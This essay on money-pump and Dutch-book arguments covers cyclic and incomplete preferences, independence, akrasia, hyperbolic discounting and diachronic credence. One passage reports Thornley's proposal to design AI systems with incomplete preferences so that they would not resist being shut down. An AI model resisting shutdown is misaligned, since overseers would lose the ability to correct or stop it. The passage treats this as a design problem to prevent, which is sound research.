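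To answer him, Rabinowicz supposes that Ines *could* settle all three answers at the start and would keep to her decision, but instead takes each offer as it comes. She could then refuse everything, just as Mara could refuse both tickets. Levi replied that her mistake is then to ignore some of her options. Rabinowicz thinks this demands too much, since nobody considers every option, and dealing with things as they come up is a fact of life. But he also draws the modest conclusion from his own pump that people who make their decisions one at a time had better avoid cyclic preferences, while someone who could decide on a whole series at once, and stick to her decision, would not need to.

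Gustafsson is less conciliatory. He agrees that paying the dean may be sensible for Ines, given her preferences. But he criticises the preferences themselves, because they are why she can't rely on herself to refuse.

Levi also objected to cycles, but his complaint was that if the dean offered Ines all three contracts at once, she would prefer another contract to whichever she picked. Rabinowicz answers that her preferences between pairs need not settle what she may choose from all three. She might reasonably choose A from the full set, even though she would choose C if only A and C were available. But she could not reasonably choose A−3 when A was available, because A−3 is just A minus 3 cents. This is why the pump compares A−3 with A. Any other outcome would also be worse than something she could have had, but it would have something in its favor.

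It can also be unclear whether someone's preferences are cyclic. In an example from John Broome, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to going mountaineering. But if the choice is between home and the mountains, he prefers the mountains, because staying at home would then be cowardly. Staying at home instead of visiting Rome and staying at home instead of going mountaineering are different outcomes, so his preferences are not cyclic.

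Ines might try the same defence, saying that paying for A when she could have kept it free is a different and much worse outcome than merely having A and a cent less. She would then refuse to pay the dean. Gustafsson objects that if people could divide outcomes as finely as they liked, no series of choices would ever count as irrational. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues that it does in Ines's case. That may be right, but it limits what she is allowed to care about, and the five-step argument was supposed to work whatever she wants. If she really hates paying for what she could have kept, this pump won't cost her anything, and its defender can't appeal to her own wants to show that she should stop hating such payments.

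### From cycles to expected utility

Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend expected utility theory as a whole. For gambles with finitely many outcomes, a person's preferences fit the theory if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. He claims to have compelling money-pump arguments for the first three, and an argument for continuity that is "almost a money-pump argument".

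A person can violate transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. Take a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. He is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but he prefers three to one. Small charges can turn this into a cycle. If a cent is enough to break his indifference, he should prefer one free lump to two lumps for 1 cent, and two lumps for 1 cent to three for 2 cents. But he likes three lumps enough to prefer them at 2 cents to one free lump, so he can be pumped in the same way as Ines.

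Independence requires that someone who prefers one prospect to another still prefers it when the same chance of some third prospect is added to both. Many people violate it. Leo, for example, would rather have $1 million for certain than an even chance of $3 million, because he doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But he would rather have a one-in-three chance of $3 million than a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since he might get nothing either way.

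Suppose Leo has a lottery ticket that gives him a two-in-three chance of reaching a final draw, where he would have an even chance of winning $3 million. His overall chance of winning is therefore one in three. He learns that if he reaches the draw, the organiser will offer him $1 million to drop out. He knows he would accept, so the offer would turn his ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which he likes less. He therefore pays the organiser a dollar in advance not to make the offer. He could have kept both his original ticket and his dollar by turning the offer down.

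Johanna Thoma objects that an argument like this holds Leo to two standards. When he reaches the draw, he should do what he then prefers, which is to take the million. He should also do well by the preferences he had at the start, which means going through with the draw. Gustafsson answers that the two standards never conflict for people who maximise expected utility, so he sees the conflict as a sign that Leo is irrational.

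Continuity requires, roughly, that a small enough risk can be worth taking. Someone violates it if she would like an extra dollar but would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get it. She might pay a cent to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, or even a one-in-a-billion risk. This may be foolish, but it isn't a sure loss, because she gets a little safety for her cent.

All these arguments rely on principles about later choices. The most important, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that what is rational at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. At the final draw, for example, it no longer matters that Leo wanted to go through with it back when he got the ticket. Gustafsson also assumes that people stay rational, and expect to stay rational, as long as they have made no mistakes, and that it is irrational to pay knowingly for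 something one could have kept for free.

Another of his principles affects how far the five-step argument can use his results. He counts a set of preferences as irrational in every situation if it would force someone to choose irrationally in even one possible situation, so it doesn't matter to him whether Ines will ever meet a dean like this one. He says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. His pumps show how such preferences can leave a person with less of what she wants, but not how often they do.

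### Options that a person cannot rank

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives an example of someone with incomplete preferences, whom we can call Felix. He prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. He can't be indifferent in both cases, because then all three would have the same utility and he would not prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Instead, he can't rank anchovy against the others. People often can't rank more serious options either, such as looking after their mother and fighting for their country, which is Jean-Paul Sartre's example.

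Felix prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. He has a pepperoni pizza, which he swaps with a friend for an anchovy one. He then swaps the anchovy for a mushroom pizza, and so ends up with a pizza he likes less than the one he started with. Wentworth and Lorell argue that incomplete preferences lead to such self-defeating choices. But Felix, unlike Ines, could have refused either swap without acting against any preference.

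Gustafsson thinks that Felix should refuse the first swap. It can't lead to anything he prefers to pepperoni, and it may lead to mushroom, which he likes less. Gustafsson generalises this into a rule of caution and then uses the rule to build a pump that leaves Felix no choice. Suppose that a cent or two makes no difference to whether Felix can rank pepperoni against anchovy. His friend makes him up to four offers, and stops as soon as he accepts one:

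1. Keep the pepperoni and pay 1 cent.
2. Keep the pepperoni and pay 2 cents.
3. Swap it for the anchovy.
4. Swap it for the anchovy and pay 1 cent.

If the agent refuses every offer, he keeps the pepperoni for nothing. At the fourth offer he might accept or refuse, since he can't rank the two results. He should therefore take the anchovy at the third offer, because refusing could lead him to pay a cent for it and couldn't get him anything he prefers. At the second offer he can't rank anchovy against pepperoni for 2 cents, so he might pay. The first offer would let him keep the pepperoni for 1 cent, and since refusing it is now risky, he pays.

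Always following the rule of caution is strange. Suppose Felix is certain that if he swapped his pepperoni for anchovy, he would then keep the anchovy. Gustafsson's rule still forbids the swap, although it would do him no harm. Gustafsson admits that this may seem puzzling, but defends it with Decision-Tree Separability. Once Felix has the anchovy, none of his remaining options makes it irrational to swap it for mushroom, so if the two swaps together are irrational, the first must be the mistake.

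### Remembering what one has passed up

Felix could more simply remember that he gave up pepperoni and refuse anything he likes less than that. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turns this idea into a rule of choice. At each point, Felix looks at the plans still open to him that his preferences allow. He may follow any of them except those worse than another such plan he could have followed earlier. If he has swapped pepperoni for anchovy, he won't go on to take the mushroom, because that plan was worse than keeping the pepperoni. In the series of four offers, he won't pay for either pizza, because he could have had it for nothing. He will either keep the pepperoni or take the anchovy at the third offer.

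The rule never makes Felix act against a preference, because it only narrows his choice where his preferences leave several plans open. Petersen proves that people who follow it never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when they are uncertain how events will turn out. He adapts the rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), in which Bradley holds that rationality does not require complete preferences. The proof doesn't apply to Ines, because it assumes that nobody's preferences form a cycle containing a strict preference.

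The rule leaves Felix's preferences incomplete, even though he sometimes acts as if they were complete. After he has given up pepperoni for anchovy, he refuses to swap the anchovy for mushroom, just as he would if he preferred anchovy. Petersen compares him to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will get there, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay, since it could just as well have gone to the water. Felix could likewise have kept the pepperoni, and tomorrow he may choose differently from the same menu.

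This is harder to say when Felix meets options he had never considered, because he can't have included them in his original plans. His past choices may then settle how he treats some pairs of options that he can't rank. But Petersen proves that some options will remain open however many choices Felix makes. A critic who cares only about behaviour may still say that, once Felix has started on a plan, he acts like someone with complete preferences. From Felix's point of view that is no objection, since he loses nothing by it.

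Petersen worked out his rule as part of a debate about artificial intelligence. Elliott Thornley had proposed designing AI systems with incomplete preferences so that they would not resist being shut down. This proposal would be less attractive if such systems kept making choices that were bad by their own standards. Others expect advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility because they think any other agent would be exploitable.

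*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues that the theorems people cite for this don't support it. The theorems show that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if its preferences satisfy certain conditions. They don't show what happens to agents that violate those conditions. Thornley adds that money-pump arguments depend on an assumption that is probably false. Harris summarises Adam Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, which rejects three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we could predict the behaviour of agents that maximise it.

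The best reply is that money pumps give agents a reason to satisfy the conditions that the theorems assume. If Gustafsson is right, agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence can be made to pay for what they could have kept. A theorem can then show that agents that satisfy these conditions and continuity maximise expected utility, but continuity has to be assumed without a money pump to support it. Gustafsson also uses completeness to argue for transitivity, and uses both to argue for the version of independence that expected utility theory needs. If Felix can avoid losses without completing his preferences, these later arguments lose a premise.

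Gustafsson would say that Felix's memory of the pepperoni is irrelevant by the time he has the anchovy. The pepperoni is gone, and letting it affect his choice is like sitting through a bad film because he paid for the ticket. This is a serious objection to a claim about what rationality requires, but step 1 is about what agents get, and Felix gets more of what he wants by remembering the pepperoni.

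### What step 1 can assume

| Preferences | Can a forewarned person be made to lose? | What the argument assumes about the person |
|---|---|---|
| A cycle, like Ines's | Yes | Takes offers one at a time, chooses by what is still available, and would pay something for what she prefers |
| Indifference that isn't transitive, like the coffee drinker's | Yes | The same, and a cent is enough to break his indifference |
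| A violation of independence, like Leo's | Yes | Chooses by what is still available, and would pay something for what he prefers |
| Options that can't be ranked, like Felix's | Only if he ignores what he has passed up | Follows the rule of caution |
| A violation of continuity | Not by these arguments | |

Felix can protect himself by choosing among options he doesn't rank, but Ines can't. When she reaches the last of Rabinowicz's three offers, she has B−2 and prefers A−3. Even if she remembers that she started with A, she can stop paying only by turning down something she prefers to what she has. Leo would likewise have to turn down $1 million that he wants. Some philosophers think that they should do this, by resolutely carrying out a plan, and Arif Ahmed has defended some cyclic preferences by proposing a rule under which Ines would refuse to pay. But either policy would require her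 to go against a preference she still has.

Only cyclic preferences count as incoherent in step 1, so that step doesn't need the argument for completeness. Gustafsson's argument against cycles doesn't rely on completeness either, but it assumes that Ines takes the dean's offers one at a time, chooses only by what she can still get, and has no special objection to paying for what she could have kept. If any of these assumptions is false, she can have cyclic preferences and still keep her money.

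## Acting against one's own judgement

Ines lost money by doing what she preferred each time the dean made an offer. Mara seems to have the opposite problem. When her alarm goes off at seven on Monday, she thinks that getting up to swim would be better for her than staying in bed, but she stays in bed. Nobody has misled her, and nothing is stopping her from getting up.

Much of the later debate about akrasia starts from Donald Davidson's 1970 definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), he counted an action as akratic if the agent does it intentionally, believes she could do something else instead, and judges that the other thing would be better, all things considered. The last condition rules out many ordinary indulgences. A man who picks chocolate mousse over dry cereal, knowing the cereal is healthier, isn't akratic if he thinks the mousse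 is the better dessert overall. Mara meets the condition, because she has already allowed for the warmth of the bed and still thinks she should swim.

Shpall (2011), in *Enkrasia, Rationality, and Commitment*, describes the mistake as believing that you ought to do something but not intending to do it. This breaks what philosophers call the enkratic requirement, to intend what you believe you ought to do. Mara could break it on Sunday evening, before she has done anything wrong, if she believed she ought to swim the next day but didn't intend to go. But failing to do what you believe you ought to do isn't always akrasia. Shpall believes he ought to stretch today but expects that he won't, because he gets absorbed in his writing and forgets. He sees nothing irrational in that.

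### Changes of mind, broken resolutions and compulsion

Akrasia is acting against what one judges best at the time. Suppose that on Sunday Mara thinks a swim the next morning would be better than another hour in bed, but on Monday, when the bed is warm and the pool is cold, she thinks the hour in bed would be better. If she then stays in bed, her preference has reversed since Sunday, but she isn't akratic, because she is doing what she now thinks best.

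Akrasia is easily confused with imprudence. *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines akrasia as the tendency to act against your own long-term interests. A commenter objected that akrasia and imprudence can each occur without the other. Someone who wholeheartedly cares more about the near future can ruin her health without ever acting against her judgement. Someone who thinks morality requires him to give away his savings, but keeps them, is akratic without being imprudent.

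A person can also break a resolution without being akratic. Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, uses "weakness of will" to mean unreasonably abandoning a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat. He imagines a man who accepts all the arguments for giving up meat but goes on eating it. If the man has repeatedly vowed to stop and keeps giving in to steak, he is weak-willed. If he cheerfully admits that he never intended to stop, he is akratic but not weak-willed. On the Monday when she changes her mind, Mara is weak-willed but not akratic, because she abandons Sunday's resolution but does what she now thinks best.

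The definition includes the word "unreasonable" because giving up a resolution can be sensible. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, shows good sense if he drinks after one. Holton first presented his account as what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will, but he later became less sure. After running experiments on how people use the term, Holton and May concluded in *What in the world is weakness of will?* that the ordinary notion is a loose cluster, and that several factors affect when people apply it.

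Finally, an akratic person could have done otherwise, unlike someone under a compulsion. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare thought that apparent cases of akrasia were often cases of compulsion, and gave the example of Medea, whose passions leave her helpless. But J. L. Austin wrote that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse." He described a diner who takes two portions of ice cream when there is only one for each guest, but doesn't snatch them or wolf them down.

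This distinction affects step 1, which is about what akratic agents *could have had*. If Mara were really unable to get up, she could not have had her swim on Monday, and staying in bed would not be a failure of rationality.

### How anyone can do it

Socrates denied that anyone acts against her own judgement of what is best. Bermúdez, in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, explains that Socrates put such behaviour down to a miscalculation of the pleasures and pains that would follow. Davidson was certain that akrasia happens, but he could see why people doubt it, because two plausible principles seem to rule it out:

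- If someone wants to do one thing more than another, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do the first if she intentionally does either of them.
- If someone judges that one thing would be better than another, then she wants to do it more.

If Mara judges that swimming would be better, the second principle implies that she wants to swim more than she wants to stay in bed. The first then implies that she won't intentionally stay in bed.

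Davidson kept both principles by distinguishing the judgement that swimming is better *in the light of everything Mara has considered* from the unqualified judgement that swimming is better. A detective might similarly think that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it. Davidson's principles apply only to the unqualified judgement, and he thought that the akratic person never makes it in favour of the better option. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, someone judges that leaving the cake would be best given all the considerations, but that eating it would be best given only how delicious it is. She then concludes from the deliciousness alone that eating it is best, and eats it.

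On this account Mara breaks Davidson's principle of continence without contradicting herself. The principle is that people should do what they judge best given all the relevant reasons they have.

Many philosophers think Davidson explained only the easier cases. Michael Bratman imagines Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine, although he has to be up early. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he isn't that stupid. He thinks it would be best to stop, but he is still drinking. Unlike the detective, Sam has reached a conclusion, so one of Davidson's two principles is probably false. Alfred Mele rejects the link between judging and wanting. He thinks the strength of a desire can fail to match how highly a person values its object, for example because the reward is close.

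### Paying for a change of preference

George Ainslie, who has studied how people and animals respond to delayed rewards, thinks that nearness affects their value in a regular way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view that a pervasive tendency to discount hyperbolically leads people to prefer smaller, earlier rewards to larger, later ones. In its simplest form, the formula is

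V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay before it comes, k measures how impatient the person is, and V is what the reward is worth to her now. Suppose that Mara's k is 1 per day, which is very impatient but keeps the arithmetic easy. She can have $50 on a certain day or $80 the day after.

| | Value of the $50 | Value of the $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days ahead | 50 / 11 = 4.5 | 80 / 12 = 6.7 |
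| On the day | 50 / 1 = 50 | 80 / 2 = 40 |

Ten days ahead, she prefers to wait for the $80, but on the day she prefers the $50. She values the two equally, at 30 each, 16 hours before the $50 is due. Her preference reverses because an extra day's delay halves the value of a reward she could have now, but takes only about a twelfth off the value of one that is ten days away.

A trader can make money from this. Ten days before Mara's voucher for the $50 falls due, he offers to exchange it for a voucher for the $80. The exchange is worth about $2.10 to her, so she pays him $2. On the day the $50 falls due, he offers to change the voucher back for $9. The exchange is now worth $10 to her, so she pays again. She ends up with the $50 she started with, having paid the trader $11.

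If Mara foresees this, she can use backward induction, as Ines did. She knows that she would change the voucher back, so she won't pay for the first exchange. This saves her the $11, but she will get $50, although she now prefers $80 a day later. She might therefore pay to secure the $80. Bermúdez represents the situation as a choice between securing the larger reward in advance at some cost and waiting to choose when the smaller one is available. Ten days ahead, holding the $50 voucher, Mara would pay up to about $2.10 for an irreversible exchange. If someone else offered her a free choice between the two rewards on the day the $50 was available, she would pay much the same amount to commit herself to the $80 in advance. A person whose preferences stayed the same could wait and take the $80 for nothing.

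Classical decision theory gives Mara no reason to hold out on the day itself, because her earlier preferences no longer count, just as Leo's no longer counted at the final draw. She would need some further reason to give them weight, or to care now about the regret she will feel later.

This pump exploits inconsistency, not impatience. Suppose Mara discounted exponentially, so that each day of delay took off the same fraction of a reward's value, in this case half. On the day, she would value the $50 at 50 and the $80 at 40, as before. A day earlier she would value them at 25 and 20, and ten days earlier at about 0.05 and 0.04. She would always prefer the $50, so the trader could never sell her the first exchange, even though she would care less about her future than she did before. The trader therefore cannot use this pump against an egoist who lives for the moment and always meant to.

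The pump doesn't depend on the exact formula either. *Four days later in Cincinnati* sets out an alternative in which an immediate reward counts in full, while every delayed reward loses a fixed share of its value and then a further fraction for each day of delay. Suppose delayed rewards count for 60 percent and lose nothing more as the delay grows. Ten days ahead, Mara values the $50 at 30 and the $80 at 48. On the day, she values them at 50 and 48. She still changes her mind, though now only when the $50 is available. The trader can still charge her twice, though only a little for the second exchange.

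### Choosing a whole series at once

Ainslie also thinks that people can use the shape of the curve against temptation. Suppose that Mara faces the same choice every day for five days. Each day she can have $50 at once or $80 the following day. If she considers today's choice alone, she takes the $50. But she can instead compare taking the early reward on all five days with taking the late one on all five:

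| Choice on | Value today of the early reward | Value today of the late reward |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (today) | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| Day 2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |
| Day 3 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| Day 4 | 12.5 | 16.0 |
| Day 5 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| All five | 114.2 | 116.0 |

Today's early reward looks better to her because it is immediate, but for each of the other days the late reward already looks better now. Over five days, these differences outweigh today's temptation. Over four days they would not, because the early rewards would total 104.2 and the late ones 102.7.

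Mara could take the $50 today and wait for the $80 on the other four days, which would be worth 50 + 76 = 126, more than either series. But tomorrow she could reason in the same way. To hold out today, she has to believe that she can't make a single exception, because what she does today shows what she will do on the other days. In Ainslie's account, people treat their present choice as a prediction of their later ones, and they make private rules about what counts as a lapse. If Mara's rule is to swim every weekday, she will see staying in bed on Monday as putting all her future swims at risk.

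Holton doubts that this is how people usually keep their resolutions. A smoker who reasons like this must believe that he will quit for good if he resists the next cigarette and will never quit if he smokes it. But many people quit only after several attempts, so one failure need not be final. Resisting once also proves little, because resolutions may get harder to keep during the first few weeks. Holton also argues that the account makes self-control too easy. It implies that people keep a resolution simply because the stronger desire wins, but keeping one usually feels like a struggle. People's pulse and blood pressure go up when experimenters ask them to act against their inclinations. In a later paper, Ainslie distinguished resolve, in his sense, from the suppression of impulses and from habit. This distinction may explain why only some self-control feels like a struggle, but it doesn't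 show that a smoker has good grounds for the two beliefs.

Private rules also have dangers. A rule needs a clear line, because if Mara's rule were to swim on most days, she could always count today as an exception. But a clear line makes each lapse more damaging. If she stays in bed one Monday, she has less reason to think she will swim for the rest of the week. The series then gives her little reason to get up on Tuesday, so one missed swim may lead to many. The rule can also become more important to her than her health. If she thinks any exception would destroy the rule, she may go swimming with a fever, which is unpleasant now and bad for her later. According to *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics*, Ainslie recognises that this sort of bargaining with oneself can lead people to act against both their short-term and their long-term interests.

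### Making the lapse worthwhile

The usual advice to akratic people is to attach a penalty to lapses. Mara could promise a friend $1,000 if she stays in bed on Monday. Bovens (1999), in *The two faces of akratics anonymous*, writes in the voice of a man who has struggled with akrasia all his life. He and his strong-willed brother gave up smoking on the same day. He told all his friends, so that he would be ashamed to start again, and he now lives in fear of their derision. His brother told nobody and has no such fear. Even when the method works, the akratic person is worse off than someone who gets the same result without it.

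Bovens also discusses a cure that makes the lapse more rewarding instead, which the philosopher Roy Sorensen advertised in the journal *Mind*. Sorensen invites anyone who suffers from akrasia to send him a cheque for $1,000. Once she does one more thing that she knows to be irrational, she can write to get her money back. But the refund makes doing it the better course, so she is no longer akratic.

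The offer is paradoxical. If the refund makes it rational for Mara to stay in bed, she has done nothing irrational and Sorensen owes her nothing. But if he owes her nothing, staying in bed is irrational and he has to pay. Bovens suggests in a footnote that Sorensen should promise to pay for an act that would be irrational without the refund.

Bovens thinks that people were using versions of this cure long before Sorensen recommended it. His examples include people who can't control their greed and become stockbrokers, and people who can't stop talking and become philosophers. Others come to pride themselves on their spontaneity, so that every impulsive act has the added benefit of confirming that they are passionate people. They have to hide from themselves how calculated this is, just as people who try to become disciplined by thinking of themselves that way have to hide from themselves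 how undisciplined they were at the start.

A greedy man may do well as a stockbroker, but the original cure ends Mara's akrasia without getting her any more of what she wants. She stays in bed, gets back her own $1,000, and still has a bad back.

### Whether akrasia is a money pump

Mara bought the bookmaker's tickets because each one looked fair to her, and Ines paid the dean because each swap gave her something she preferred. But when Mara akratically stays in bed on Monday, she judges that to be the worse option even as she does it. Her judgements may be fully consistent, and her loss doesn't show that anything is wrong with them, because it comes from her failure to act on them.

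An akratic person can still be easy to exploit. Suppose that on Sunday Mara pays a neighbour $5 to come round at seven and pull her out of bed, and on Monday she pays him another $5 to go away. She ends up $10 poorer and still in bed, where she would have been anyway. The neighbour makes $10 whether her preference has reversed or she is akratic. But if her preference has reversed, each payment seems worthwhile to her when she makes it, as in the voucher case, whereas if she is akratic, she thinks the second payment is a mistake even as she makes it.

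Economists who infer preferences from choices can't draw this distinction. They can see that she wasted $10 by paying the neighbour twice, but they will attribute this to a change in her preferences. If she had stayed in bed without ever involving the neighbour, they would see no loss.

Hare similarly thought that sincerely judging that one ought to do something involves telling oneself to do it, and that nobody sincerely accepts such a command without obeying it if she can. On this view, if Mara could have got up, she didn't sincerely judge that she ought to. Perhaps she meant only that most people would say she ought to. People do sometimes profess standards they don't accept, but this is hard to believe of Mara, who makes the same resolution every week.

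Davidson's principles connected what a person wants both to what she does and to what she judges best, but what Mara does conflicts with what she judges best. Step 1 applies to her only if what she wants most is what she judges best. She can't easily deny that it is, since she agrees that the swim would have been better for her and she cares only about what is better for her. Step 1 fits other people less well, such as the man who keeps his savings. He fails to do what he thinks best, but he may have everything he wants.

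### When the judgement is wrong

All this assumes that Mara is right about swimming, but judgements about what is best can be mistaken. Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to hand over his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he can't bring himself to do it, so his akrasia leads him to do the right thing. In judging that he ought to hand Jim over, he thinks mainly of the property rights of Jim's owner and leaves out his own affection for Jim.

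The philosopher Nomy Arpaly gives an example closer to self-interest. Emily has always thought that she should take a PhD in chemistry. She grows restless and sad during the programme, but whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and decides to carry on. In fact, she isn't suited to chemistry and has very good reasons to leave. If she left on impulse because of how she felt, she would be acting against her judgement but doing what she ought to do. Arpaly thinks that Emily would also be acting rationally, even if she couldn't explain why, because her best judgement is "just another belief" and leaving would fit most of her other beliefs and desires.

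Philosophers who think akrasia is always irrational reply that Emily has still reasoned badly, because ignoring her own conclusion about what she has most reason to do is a mistake even if things turn out well. The Encyclopedia.com article *Weakness of the Will* describes akratic actions as at least to some degree "subjectively irrational", because they clash with beliefs the agent has acquired rationally. This is convincing for a student who goes to a party when he knows he should study, but less so for Emily, who kept her belief only by discounting the evidence of her own unhappiness.

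Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't show that Emily loses by acting against her judgement. She may be irrational to leave, but she is better off for it, and with perfect self-control she would have spent more years on a subject that made her miserable. Self-control gets people more of what they want only if their judgements are better than the impulses they resist. Mara's probably are, since she has thought about her back and wants to stay in bed mainly because she is already there. But someone who can't tell whether she is more like Mara or Emily could make herself worse off by strengthening her will.

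Mara could also stop being akratic by telling herself, as she turns off the alarm, that one swim makes no difference. If akrasia were always the worse fault, she would have an incentive to do this. Alison McIntyre, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, thinks doing so would usually make her less rational. A person who gives in to temptation while admitting that she shouldn't at least still recognizes her reasons. If Mara still believes on Monday that she ought to be in the pool, she has a reason to set the alarm for Tuesday.

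## Losses spread over time and the interests of one's later self

Ruth's credences obey the laws of probability, so the bookmaker could not take $2 from her as he did from Mara. But those laws apply only to her credences at one time, not to how they should change when she learns something, so a bookmaker who can come back tomorrow may still be able to profit from her.

Ruth's credence that it will rain tomorrow morning is 0.5. Ajax is racing in the afternoon and runs well on wet ground, so her credence that he will win, given rain, is 0.6. (A credence in one thing given another is the credence in both divided by the credence in the second, here 0.3 / 0.5.) Under the standard rule, called conditionalization, if she learns only that it has rained, her credence that he will win should become 0.6. Ruth instead plans to lower her credence in every favourite when the ground is wet, so if it rains,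 her credence that Ajax will win will be only 0.4.

David Lewis devised a way to exploit such a plan, and Paul Teller reported it in 1973. The bookmaker sells Ruth a $10 ticket on Ajax today for $6, with a refund if it stays dry. He also sells her a $2 ticket on rain for $1. If it rains, he buys the Ajax ticket back for $4 before the race. Each price is fair by the credences she has when she agrees to it.

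| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Ajax ticket, bought for $6 | −$2 (sold back for $4) | $0 (refunded) |
| Rain ticket, bought for $1 | +$1 | −$1 |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 |

If she had planned to go up to 0.8 instead, he would have reversed the two trades on Ajax. If she had planned on 0.6, he would have had to buy the ticket back for what she paid.

People can change their minds without running this risk. If a forecast might push Ruth's credence in rain either up or down, the bookmaker doesn't know whether to buy or sell a bet on rain. But he can exploit her plan because they both know in advance which way her price for Ajax will move if it rains.

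### Seeing the second offer coming

Since Ruth knows her own plan, she can see the loss coming. Patrick Maher and Isaac Levi objected that she could therefore refuse today's tickets, and the bookmaker would have nothing to buy back. Rabinowicz describes how Brian Skyrms answered them in 1993. Suppose that if it rains, the bookmaker will offer Ruth $4 for a $10 ticket on Ajax *whatever* she does today. If she doesn't have one, she can write him one and owe him $10 if Ajax wins. Tomorrow she will think $4 a fair price. Today she thinks it is $2 too low, so the prospect of that sale already costs her a dollar on average:

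0.5 × (4 − 0.6 × 10) = −1

Refusing today's tickets won't change this. If the bookmaker adds 10 cents for every bet she accepts, she does 20 cents better on average by taking both tickets today than by taking neither. So she accepts every bet and loses 70 cents if it rains and 80 cents if it doesn't.

The calculation also shows that Ruth loses because tomorrow she will sell for $4 something that she now thinks would be worth $6. Today's tickets only spread that loss evenly over wet and dry weather. She would have the same trouble without a bookmaker, in any decision that depended on Ajax's chances.

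### Credences one expects to have

Similar trades cause losses for anyone who expects her later credence in something to be too high, or expects it to be too low. Bas van Fraassen showed in 1984 that to avoid such losses a person must obey a principle he called Reflection, which requires, for example, that her credence in something today be 0.4 on the supposition that her credence in it tomorrow will be 0.4.

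Reflection is hard to accept as a general rule. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, recounts a case from David Christensen. A woman has heard that her drink contains a drug that will make her 95 percent sure that she isn't more than 90 percent sure of anything. If Reflection were a requirement of rationality, she would have to be irrational now because she might be irrational later, and Christensen finds that absurd. W. J. Talbott's example involves only ordinary forgetting, so everyone is exposed to the kind of loss it describes. Ruth is certain that she had porridge this morning, and expects that in a year she will have no idea. A trader could sell her a ticket that pays $10 if she had porridge for $10 today and buy it back next year for $3, as long as she had also forgotten what she paid.

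Exposure can also depend on how well a person knows her own mind. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) describe someone who will learn the result of a coin toss if it lands heads, but whose credence in heads will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Her credence in heads is 0.5 today, and she expects it to average 0.75 tomorrow. A bookmaker can buy a $10 ticket on heads from her for $5 and sell it back tomorrow for $10 if the coin lands heads or $5 if it lands tails. If he also buys a $5 ticket on tails from her for $2.50, he makes $2.50 for certain.

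If she is still unsure, she ought to be able to infer that the coin landed tails. Perhaps she can't, because she doesn't know how sure she is. But if she reliably acts on her credences, she can find out from the price she names for heads. Zollman and Dorst conclude that such a person will either correct herself or remain exploitable, unless the bookmaker has to fix all his offers in advance. If her actions follow her credences only loosely, she might go on violating Reflection, perhaps rationally.

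### Two people with one bank account

Christensen's main objection is that a bookmaker can do the same thing to two people at once. Suppose a husband's credence in rain is 0.4 and his wife's is 0.6. The bookmaker sells her a $10 ticket on rain for $6 and buys one from him for $4. Together they lose $2 whether or not it rains, but nobody would infer that either of them is irrational, because sensible people can disagree about the weather. Ruth is in the same position as the couple if she has the wife's credence today and the husband's tomorrow. If the couple's loss doesn't reveal a fault in either of them, Ruth's reveals one in her only if there is some further reason why her selves at different times must agree.

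Miller points out that this objection is a problem for Christensen, who accepts conditionalization, because bets over time are its main support. Talbott gave up both conditionalization and Reflection. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, counts people as incoherent only if they would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. By this test, the argument for the laws of probability succeeds and the argument for Reflection fails, but she does not settle the case of conditionalization.

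Miller sees no principled reason to blame people only for inconsistency at a single moment. He compares all these cases to what computer scientists call a Byzantine failure, in which one part of a system reports a wrong value and no other part can detect and correct it. Two friends who get different totals when they add up a restaurant bill are an example, and so is one person who adds it up twice and gets different totals. But he doesn't treat freedom from such failures as a standard for human beings. His comparison also fits disagreements about arithmetic better than disagreements about the weather, since the husband and wife may disagree about the weather without either having made a mistake.

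The five-step argument depends more on who loses the money than on who is at fault. The couple have a reason to do something about the bookmaker because they share an account, but they needn't agree about the rain. They could decide that only one of them will bet, or that neither will sell a ticket for less than the other paid. Ruth also shares a bank account, and much else, with her later self, so she may have a reason to coordinate her bets over time, but it doesn't follow that she has a reason to make her credences agree.

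### Whether one's decisions must form a whole

Levi rejected arguments from bets over time on the same grounds as the money pump, since Ruth can't refuse tomorrow's offer today. He accepted arguments from simultaneous bets, because Mara could have turned down both of her tickets at once. But Rabinowicz observes that Levi's later claim that it is a mistake to ignore any of one's options would make both kinds of argument worthless, because the loss would be blamed entirely on deciding piecemeal.

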